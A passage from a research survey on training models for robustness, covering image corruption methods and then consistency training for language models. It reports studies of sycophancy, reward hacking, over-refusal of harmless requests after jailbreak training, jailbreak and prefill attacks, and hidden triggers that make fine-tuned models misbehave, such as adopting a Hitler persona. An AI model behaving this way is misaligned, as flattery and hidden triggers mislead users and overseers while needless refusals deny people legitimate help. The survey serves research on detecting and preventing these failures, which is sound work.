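Tables have no obvious equivalent of the fog or rotation used to corrupt images. *SCARF* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) corrupts a row by choosing 60% of its columns at random and replacing each value with one from the same column elsewhere in the table. For example, one patient's age might be replaced with another's. Each value stays plausible by itself, even if the combination is odd.

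The network first trains without labels, to match each row with its own corrupted copy. In a batch of N rows, let s_ij be the similarity between the network's representation of row i and its representation of the corrupted copy of row j. The loss for row i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / ((1/N) · Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)) ],

where the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low only if row i is closer to its own copy than to the copies of other rows. This contrast rules out collapse, because a network with one representation for everything could not tell the copies apart. Developers then add a classification layer and train the whole network on labelled rows.

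Bahri and colleagues tested SCARF on 69 datasets. Compared with no pretraining, it raised accuracy by a relative 2.4% on average, and by 3.7% when only a quarter of the training rows had labels. These averages overstate the typical gain because they cover only datasets where the two methods differed fairly clearly. Pretraining the network to reconstruct the original row from the same corrupted copy helped almost as much with full labels (2.2%) but less than half as much with a quarter of them (1.7%). Giving corrupted rows their original label worked less well, perhaps because a row with 60% of its values corrupted often no longer fits that label.

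These gains were all measured on familiar inputs, since the test rows were a random sample of the same table. SCARF might help when one column becomes unreliable, because it trains the network to recognise rows from whichever columns remain, but the experiments don't test this.

For images, DINO, the method of Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, needs neither labels nor a comparison with other images. It cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph. A student network processes all of them, and a teacher network with the same architecture processes only the large ones. Training minimises

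Σ over large crops x, Σ over other crops x′ of H(P_teacher(x), P_student(x′)), where H(a, b) = −Σ a · log b.

The student may get a crop that shows only the cow's ear and have to match the teacher's output for most of the cow. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) notes that this kind of cropping also improves several other methods of learning from unlabelled images.

The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, θ_t ← λ · θ_t + (1 − λ) · θ_s, with λ starting at 0.996, and are not trained directly on the loss. To prevent collapse, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops one output from dominating for every image, and uses a low softmax temperature, which stops all outputs from becoming equal. DINO also changes the crops' colours and blurs them, so a network trained with it has already been trained on at least one kind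 of corruption in ImageNet-C.

### Adversarial training

AugMix and Gaussian noise prepare a network for changes drawn at random. Adversarial training prepares it for the worst change within a fixed limit:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any one pixel value. Its limit, ε, is typically 8/255 of the full range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, too little for most people to notice. The maximum here is over changes tailored to each image, whereas learned noise uses one generator for all images.

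Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, moves the pixel slightly in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that leaves the permitted range. After about ten steps, the network trains on the resulting image with the original label.

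*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classified 94.8% of clean images correctly and none of the images that PGD had altered. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images to 84.2% and raised accuracy on altered images to 44.8%. Because PGD can miss the most harmful change, the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than 44.8%.

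Adversarial training protects against small changes of any pattern, including those chosen by an attacker who knows the network's weights. It does not protect against fog, which changes most pixels by much more than 4/255. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was only 29.1% accurate on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary network, and that fog and contrast changes were especially harmful. In the AugMix experiments on the smaller CIFAR-10-C images, however, adversarial training cut the average error slightly, from 29.0% to 27.2%.

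### Recent scores on ImageNet-C

In 2026, Yang and colleagues compared several ways of training a ResNet-50. Mixup blends pairs of images along with their labels, and TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image at a random strength. The "modern recipe" combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
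|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 |
| Modern recipe with Suppress and Diversify | 79.5% | 61.5 |

AugMix gained 3.9 points here, compared with 12.2 in the original experiments. The original network trained for 180 epochs (passes through the data), and a shorter schedule here may explain part of the difference. Much simpler methods now do at least as well. Some of the modern recipe's advantage is just better accuracy on all images, as with the older ResNets.

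Suppress and Diversify, the method in the last row, uses corrupted copies to choose which filters to keep in the network's first layers. Early in training, it compares how these filters respond to clean and corrupted versions of the same images. It keeps the half whose responses change least and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of the filters it kept. On ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger network, it lowered mCE from 53.6 to 50.7 but also lowered clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%.

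The largest models trained on image crops do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 and a clean accuracy of 88.4% for a seven-billion-parameter model, using a simple classifier on its frozen representations. In the same comparison, its predecessor DINOv2 had an mCE of 24.1, while PE and SigLIP 2, both trained on images with accompanying text, had 22.7 and 30.0.

The crops are only part of the explanation, because model size also makes a large difference. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) gives an mCE of 54.3 for the small version of DINOv2, 42.8 for the base version and 31.4 for the large one, all trained on the same images.

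ImageNet-C is also a weaker test of such models than of networks trained only on clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with the same kinds of blur, noise and bad weather in LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web. They built a replacement from six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Many of the 58 models they tested had similar, high scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but very different scores on the new distortions.

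This weakens ImageNet-C as a test of unfamiliar inputs, but it is little evidence against training on corrupted copies, since the web data in effect already included them. Scale has not removed every weakness either. *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model trained on web images and captions, starting at the third of the five severity levels.

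### Costs

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy the most. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 better. On CIFAR-100, the ten models with an exact architectural match were on average 14.0 points less accurate. The paired networks also differed in training recipe and sometimes in data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

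One answer is that losing ten points of clean accuracy can be acceptable where attackers are likely, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network got nothing right under attack. Where they are unlikely, the milder methods reduce clean accuracy much less. Gaussian noise lowered it by 0.2 points and Suppress and Diversify by about one, while AugMix raised it. Rusak and colleagues kept half of every batch clean to preserve clean accuracy.

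The extra computation is a smaller objection. AugMix needs three predictions per training image instead of one, and Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. But the extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished network runs at the same speed as before. Developers can also start from an existing network, as Rusak and colleagues did. Suppress and Diversify adds about a third of a second to each 38-minute training epoch.

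The more serious danger is training a network to ignore features that determine the correct answer. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues show a bird whose class changes when a program swaps its colours, and a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down. In such cases, a consistency penalty would train the network to give the same answer for two images that need different answers. ImageNet-C would not reveal the mistake, because its corruptions are meant to keep the correct answer the same.

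The usual reply is to choose operations that suit the task and to keep the copies close to the original, as AugMix's final blending step is meant to do. More mixing is not always better. Adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%, possibly because more of the blended images no longer matched their labels.

Another response is to train the network to identify a change instead of ignoring it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues gave a classifier the second task of predicting whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Texture alone rarely reveals which way up a zebra is, so the task rewards learning its shape. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. If a copy is so damaged that nobody could recognise the object, developers can instead train the network to make low-confidence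 predictions.

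## The view that networks should train on corrupted copies: language models

A language model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may switch to Sydney if the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". Researchers call this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, notes that OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o because its flattery frustrated users. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text, such as a fictional framing, so that the model fulfils it when it would refuse the same request made directly.

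In both sycophancy and jailbreaks, text that should make no difference changes the model's response. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, therefore treat both as failures of invariance, much like an image classifier's errors in fog, and propose a similar remedy. They pair a clean prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", with a wrapped one, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" Consistency training uses the model's own response to the clean prompt as the target for the wrapped one, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

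Using the model's own responses also keeps the targets up to date. A fixed collection of good answers becomes outdated when the developer changes its policy on what to refuse, and training on answers from an older model can make a newer one worse. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they fine-tuned it on its own answers instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

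### Matching the output

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, has two steps:

1. Before training, the model responds to the clean prompt x. The developer saves the response y, for example "The capital is Canberra."
2. The developer fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt x̃, by minimising −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x̃, earlier tokens of y), where y_t is the response's t-th token and θ stands for the model's weights.

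Training on the saved response prevents collapse, because a model that gave the same useless answer to every prompt would have a high loss. But BCT doesn't check whether that response is right. If the model originally answered that the capital is Melbourne, BCT trains it to keep giving that answer whatever the user suggests.

### Matching the activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. If the wrapped prompt produced the same lists as the clean one, the added text could have little influence on the response.

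Irpan and colleagues first tested this idea without any training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on wrapped questions and overwrote its activations with those recorded on the clean versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting a single middle layer raised the figure only to 65%.

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is

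average over positions t and layers l of ‖h_θ(x̃; t, l) − h_θ₀(x; t, l)‖²,

where h is the residual stream and θ₀ stands for the original weights, which stay fixed. If two numbers in the stream are 1.0 and 2.0 for the clean prompt and 1.5 and 1.0 for the wrapped one, they contribute 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 to the squared distance. Training moves only the wrapped side.

The comparison needs matching positions in the two prompts. Irpan and colleagues used only the ending that both prompts share, here "What is the capital of Australia?", because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. This restriction makes ACT weaker against jailbreaks that add text at the end. It may also explain why Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy only 64% of the time after ACT, compared with 86% with overwriting.

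ACT and BCT both made Gemma 3 4B less sycophantic, but they seem to change a model in different ways. During BCT, the distance between the model's activations on clean and wrapped prompts rose, and ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss.

### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only training pairs in which the model refused the clean request but fulfilled the wrapped one. They measured attack success on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They tested for over-refusal on two other sets, XSTest and WildJailbreak, which contain harmless requests that look harmful.

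On ClearHarm, BCT cut the attack success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. Averaged over the two test sets of each kind, the results were:

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's responses | 12.6% | 85.1% |

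BCT stopped most attacks, but the model went from refusing about 6% of the harmless requests to refusing about 25%. Ordinary users would notice a smaller change, since these requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones. The harmless sets are also small (86 and 105 requests), so the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmless requests the model answered after BCT is wide, from 66.5% to 83.8%. Irpan and colleagues picked the BCT run that best balanced safety and helpfulness on separate validation data, and some other runs lost less helpfulness but were less safe. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this.

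The last row weakens the case for fresh responses. The older model there was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and training on its refusals made the model somewhat less safe but left it answering far more harmless requests. Stale targets seem to do serious damage only when the older model is much weaker, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve on sycophancy because it already avoided the user's wrong answer 86.0% of the time. BCT raised this to 89.2%, while ACT's 86.7% was within the margin of error. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, improved more, from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT. Its MMLU accuracy also rose slightly with both methods.

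### Training on the model's own mistakes

BCT trains on good responses only. If the deployed model nevertheless begins a response with reasons for choosing Sydney, nothing in its training showed it how to recover. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), the method of Han and colleagues, trains on whatever the model currently writes. At each step:

1. The model being trained, called the student, responds to the wrapped prompt x̃.
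2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, receives the clean prompt x and assigns a probability to each token of the student's response.
3. For each token y_t, the program computes δ_t = log p_student(y_t | x̃, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens).
4. Training adjusts the student to lower δ on average.

Suppose the next token decides the answer, and the student gives Sydney a probability of 60% and Canberra 40%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. δ is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for Sydney and ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81 for Canberra. The average, weighted by how often the student samples each, is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75. This is the reverse KL divergence for that token, and it is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. It is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's responses, whereas BCT averages over the teacher's.

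Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT, which is supervised fine-tuning on saved responses, using three open-weight models for each task. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT cut the biased reasoning rate, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway, by 76–85%, while BCT cut it by 36–72%.

In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, and the wrapped prompt attributed a wrong answer to "a leading expert". After supervised fine-tuning, the model cited the trial that linked high-dose beta-carotene supplements to lung cancer and identified that option as the scientifically supported one, but still chose the expert's answer. The model trained with OPCT cited the same trial and answered correctly.

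Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it whenever it obtained harmful content. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of held-out harmful requests against undefended models, 5% against models trained with BCT and close to 0% against models trained with OPCT. (The paper's abstract reports an 87% defence rate for BCT, but the detailed results give roughly 95%.) BCT's failures were concentrated in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, where the attacker succeeded 12% of the time.

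The two methods differed more in their side effects. Supervised training against sycophancy lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 percentage points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. With OPCT, its scores stayed within about seven points of the original ones. After jailbreak training with BCT, the same model scored below 10% on all three tests, while OPCT preserved much more of its ability.

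A collapse that severe is probably not typical of BCT, since Irpan and colleagues saw little change in MMLU accuracy. In the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for BCT than for OPCT and trained on 100 harmful requests for up to nine epochs. These settings may have caused some of the damage. OPCT is slower because the student has to write new responses throughout training. Three OPCT runs on sycophancy took about 48 hours in total, while six supervised runs took about 2.5 hours.

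OPCT can also give the extra text to the teacher. Han and colleagues gave the teacher a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and gave the student only the user's request, such as a parent asking for a snack recipe. The student learned to warn about hazards the user had not mentioned, including in subject areas missing from the training data. On this task, OPCT beat supervised fine-tuning for two of the three models and matched it for the third, but it made one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, more likely to refuse harmless requests.

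### Other targets inside the transformer

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, with several "heads" that each assign weights to the earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, built a consistency target for each part:

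- Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure used in AugMix, between a head's weights on the clean prompt and its weights on the wrapped one.
- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) penalises the cosine distance 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) between the MLP's activations a on the clean prompt and b on the wrapped one. This distance ignores the overall size of the activations.

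AttCT and MLPCT both reduced sycophancy more than BCT did. Averaged over five models, the biased reasoning rate fell to about 2% of its original level with AttCT and 19% with MLPCT.

BCT was much better when the problem was in the response instead of the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model tends to continue in the same direction. A transformer computes each position from earlier ones only, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without the supplied opening. AttCT, MLPCT and ACT compare those activations, so they have no difference to train on. BCT compares the predictions that come after the opening. With some ordinary refusals added to its training data, it completely removed the effect of these attacks.

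The results were similar for what the team calls adversarial frustration, in which Gemma models produce text that resembles distress after a user has rejected their work many times. BCT almost eliminated this behaviour, while all three activation-based methods made it worse.

Gautam and colleagues tested three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on four problems to see whether training against one failure affects others. Lower is better in every column. The sycophancy figures are relative to the untrained model, and the frustration score runs from 0 to 10.

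| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Effect of prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues suggest that in both cases, confident but misleading text pushes the model towards the wrong response. Training against frustration, by contrast, raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. A model that has learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure will also keep helping when it should refuse.

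Oddly, training against jailbreaks improved every measure in the jailbreak row except resistance to jailbreaks, and the attack success rate stayed at about 50%. Irpan and colleagues had cut it from 76.4% to 11.0% on ClearHarm with the same method and model family size, so the outcome must depend heavily on details such as the choice of training pairs. Each row covers only one model and one method, so the table is better evidence that side effects occur than of which ones to expect.

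Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and a reinforcement-learning method on the same data, using two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. But every training prompt put the suggestion before the question, and the benefit was usually much smaller when the suggestion came after the answer options. When it came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced this tendency by less than a tenth. BCT also worked for suggestions at the end when it was trained with suggestions in four positions, though on Llama-3.1-8B this halved the benefit for suggestions at the front.

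The models also kept the internal mechanism for following suggestions, which earlier work had traced to a few attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, 60–91% of the remaining errors disappeared, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. Consistency training seems to weaken the signal that reaches the answer without removing the mechanism that carries it.

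### Emergent misalignment and inoculation

Fine-tuning can also create bad behaviour on inputs far from the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user may praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that have nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it even with harmless training data, by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

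Their explanation is that the model treats such examples as signs of a malicious character and shifts its general behaviour to match. If so, giving the model another explanation for the examples should prevent the shift. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaving that instruction out when the model is in use. Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same with and without some added text, whereas inoculation teaches it to behave differently.

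Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to do both. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

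The training loss may explain why this works. If the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If the added instruction raises that probability to 90%, the loss starts at 0.1, so there is little left to reduce by changing how the model behaves without the instruction. In support of this account, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions which elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards. Tan and colleagues found that a very similar instruction that left out the unwanted trait had no protective effect.

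Inoculation with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Wichers and colleagues applied the method to training data that contain both a useful skill and a bad habit. One of their datasets contained solved mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn either to solve the problems or to agree with the user. Inoculation reduced the bad habit with little loss of skill. However, the developer must know in advance which behaviour to name, and in some cases the trained models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

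The larger difficulty is that the right prompt may still bring out the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, and inoculated them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models trained on such data gave their name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the format of those 90 answers. Seven of the ten inoculated copies did so in at most 1% of replies. But when the instruction was in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Similar instructions also triggered the behaviour, as did the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rates varied widely between copies.

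Harmless prompts can act as triggers too. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when the prompt described them as honest or truth-seeking. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Training on the model's own responses helped in part, as it did with OPCT. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions while instructed to do so. When given the exact instruction again, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and about 22% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, similar or opposite instructions had no observed effect. Training on the model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

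Hidden triggers can also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 25%. A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the mixture was safe.

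Consistency training is one way to deal with the trigger. Gautam and colleagues recorded the good behaviour of inoculated models without the instruction, then used BCT to train the models to behave the same way with it. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero in three open-weight models, even when the team paraphrased the instruction. Each model answered eight questions five times per test, so a misalignment rate of a few per cent in any one model could easily have gone unnoticed.

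### What consistency preserves

That repair worked because the models already behaved well without the instruction. The main objection to consistency training is that it spreads whatever the model does on clean prompts, good or bad. Irpan and colleagues accept this, so they kept only the harmful requests that the model had refused. But this filtering requires someone to decide what counts as good behaviour, so the method loses part of the advantage of needing no labels.

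Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the objection on open-weight models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One group exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking), another had emergent misalignment, and a third confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. A fourth relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. The team then applied several kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination of those two methods and a type of misbehaviour. The average changes in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, were:

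| Misbehaviour before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading patterns | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The sycophancy row supports the objection. ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT made it worse in 13, which could be chance. Africa and Mani explain the contrast with earlier successes by noting that Irpan and colleagues started from normally trained models, whose clean responses were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic from the start, so the targets often contained the same fault. It is not obvious how sycophancy got into the targets, because the clean prompt in their published example only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with.

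Reward hacking and emergent misalignment are harder to reconcile with the objection, since those models also misbehaved before training and yet improved a great deal. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training strengthens habits that are stable across prompts and weakens brittle ones. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. To measure this variation, they compared replies from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The two models' replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect at best, because it compares two models rather than one model's behaviour on different prompts.

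Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. The wrapped prompts contained cues known to bring out the misbehaviour, so the models may have behaved better on the clean prompts, and training would then have spread that better behaviour to the wrapped ones. But fine-tuning the models on their own responses, without training for consistency, lowered reward hacking by only 7.1 points on average, so this explanation does not account for most of the effect of ACT and BCT.

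The starting model also mattered. Across the methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models, which had not been trained as assistants before the experiment, but barely changed it in the versions that had. This suggests that developers should correct sycophancy before applying consistency training. Africa and Mani also recommend repeating safety tests at the end, because compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

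Even a well-behaved model makes factual mistakes, and consistency training can preserve them even when the user suggests the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues took questions that their models answered incorrectly and added either the correct answer or another wrong one as the user's suggestion. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

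This follows from the training target, because a model can minimise every one of these losses by ignoring the suggestion, whether or not it is right. The suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but the Gemma model's own answer disagreed with it in 144 of those, so on those questions BCT trained the model to keep its wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right. The models then lost less of their responsiveness to correct suggestions, but they also resisted wrong ones less.

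They point to reinforcement learning as a more promising approach. Qian Wang and colleagues trained models with suggestions that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Their models still did well when the suggestion was right. But this method requires knowing the correct answers, and consistency training had seemed attractive largely because it doesn't.

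## The view that meta-learning or a second model can close the gap

Consistency training weakens the effect of a change that someone has already thought of, such as a user's wrong suggestion placed before the question. Supporters of meta-learning or a second model hope for an ability that carries over to changes nobody listed. Some use meta-learning to give the network practice on many tasks or simulated shifts. Others leave the network unchanged and train a second model, called a meta-model, on the network's outputs, activations or training behaviour.

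### Simulating a shift at every training step

Suppose a developer has labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same seven kinds of object, and the finished network will have to recognise sketches. Ordinary training pools the three styles, which researchers call domains. In *Learning to Generalize*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) instead proposed meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which repeats these steps:

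1. Split the domains into pseudo-training domains (say, photographs and paintings) and pseudo-test domains (cartoons).
2. Compute the loss F on the pseudo-training domains and take a trial step from the current weights Θ to Θ − αF′(Θ). Here F′ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and α is the step size.
3. Compute the loss G on the pseudo-test domains, using the trial weights.
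4. Return to Θ and update it to reduce both losses.

The full objective is

min over Θ of F(Θ) + β · G(Θ − αF′(Θ)),

where β sets the weight of the pseudo-test loss. The trial step makes the difference, because the objective is low only if learning from photographs and paintings also helps with cartoons. For small α it is approximately

F(Θ) + β · G(Θ) − αβ · F′(Θ) · G′(Θ).

The last term is a dot product, which is large when the two gradients point in the same direction.

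Suppose the cow classifier has one weight that controls its reliance on shape and another that controls its reliance on ground colour. On the pseudo-training domains the gradient is (−1, −3), so increasing either weight would reduce the loss. On the pseudo-test domain, where many cows stand on sand, the gradient is (−1, +1), so relying more on ground colour would increase the loss. The gradients add up to (−2, −2), so pooled training would increase both weights. Their dot product is 1 − 3 = −2, which adds 2αβ to the MLDG objective. MLDG can reduce this penalty by moving to weights at which the domains no longer conflict over ground colour. But if cows stand on grass in every domain, there is no such conflict for MLDG to reduce.

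Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a collection of 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% with pooled training and 70.0% with MLDG. Accuracy rose most on sketches, from 53.1% to 59.0%. Without the trial step (α = 0), the average was 67.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from the simulated shift. However, they give no margin of error.

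They also trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, using six pole lengths and testing on three others. MLDG scored 165 out of a possible 200, and pooled training scored 97. But the pooled result varied widely between runs, and a controller trained on a single random length scored 134, so pooling was a weak baseline here. The gains on images have not held up well either. In DomainBed, a later and larger comparison, carefully tuned pooled training did about as well as MLDG.

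### Adapting from a few labelled examples

*Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, traces MLDG to an earlier method called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). MAML looks for starting weights φ from which a network can learn a new task quickly. For each training task t, it takes a step on a few labelled examples,

θ_t = φ − α∇L(φ; examples from task t),

and then adjusts φ so that θ_t does well on other examples from the same task. This requires second derivatives, which are expensive. A variant called FOMAML ignores them, and another called Reptile takes several ordinary steps on a task and then moves φ part of the way towards the result. Unlike MLDG, all three need some labelled examples from the new conditions.

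Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, tested when meta-learning helps. They built 243 tasks in which a network must decide whether a five-second ground-motion recording contains an earthquake. The background noise was real and the earthquakes were simulated, with each task using a different combination of five simulator settings that had three levels each. They grouped the tasks by similarity and set aside one group of 102 for testing. A second test, with a stronger shift, used 35 sets of real earthquake recordings.

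They compared Reptile and FOMAML with ordinary training on the pooled tasks, and fine-tuned every network on a few labelled recordings from each test task. On the real earthquakes, meta-learning did at least as well as ordinary training in nearly every setting. Its advantage was clearest when labelled data were scarce, and the meta-learned networks usually adapted within a few steps and overfitted less. On the simulated test tasks, the results were mixed. The advantage shrank as the networks and the amount of data grew.

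With plenty of training data, a network trained from scratch on each set of real earthquakes beat both approaches. Myren and colleagues suggest that extensive earlier training leaves a network "dug in", so that it needs more new examples to learn something very different. Their accuracy comparison somewhat favours all the fine-tuned networks, because it uses the best accuracy reached at any step, and a user would need extra labelled data to know when to stop fine-tuning. Even their largest network is small by current standards, so the study supports meta-learning mainly for small scientific models with few labels.

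### Networks trained on synthetic tables

Prior-fitted networks take meta-learning much further by treating an entire dataset as one training example. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables. Each table comes from a random structural causal model, a graph in which each quantity depends on its causes plus noise. TabPFN receives some rows with labels and others without, and learns to predict the missing labels.

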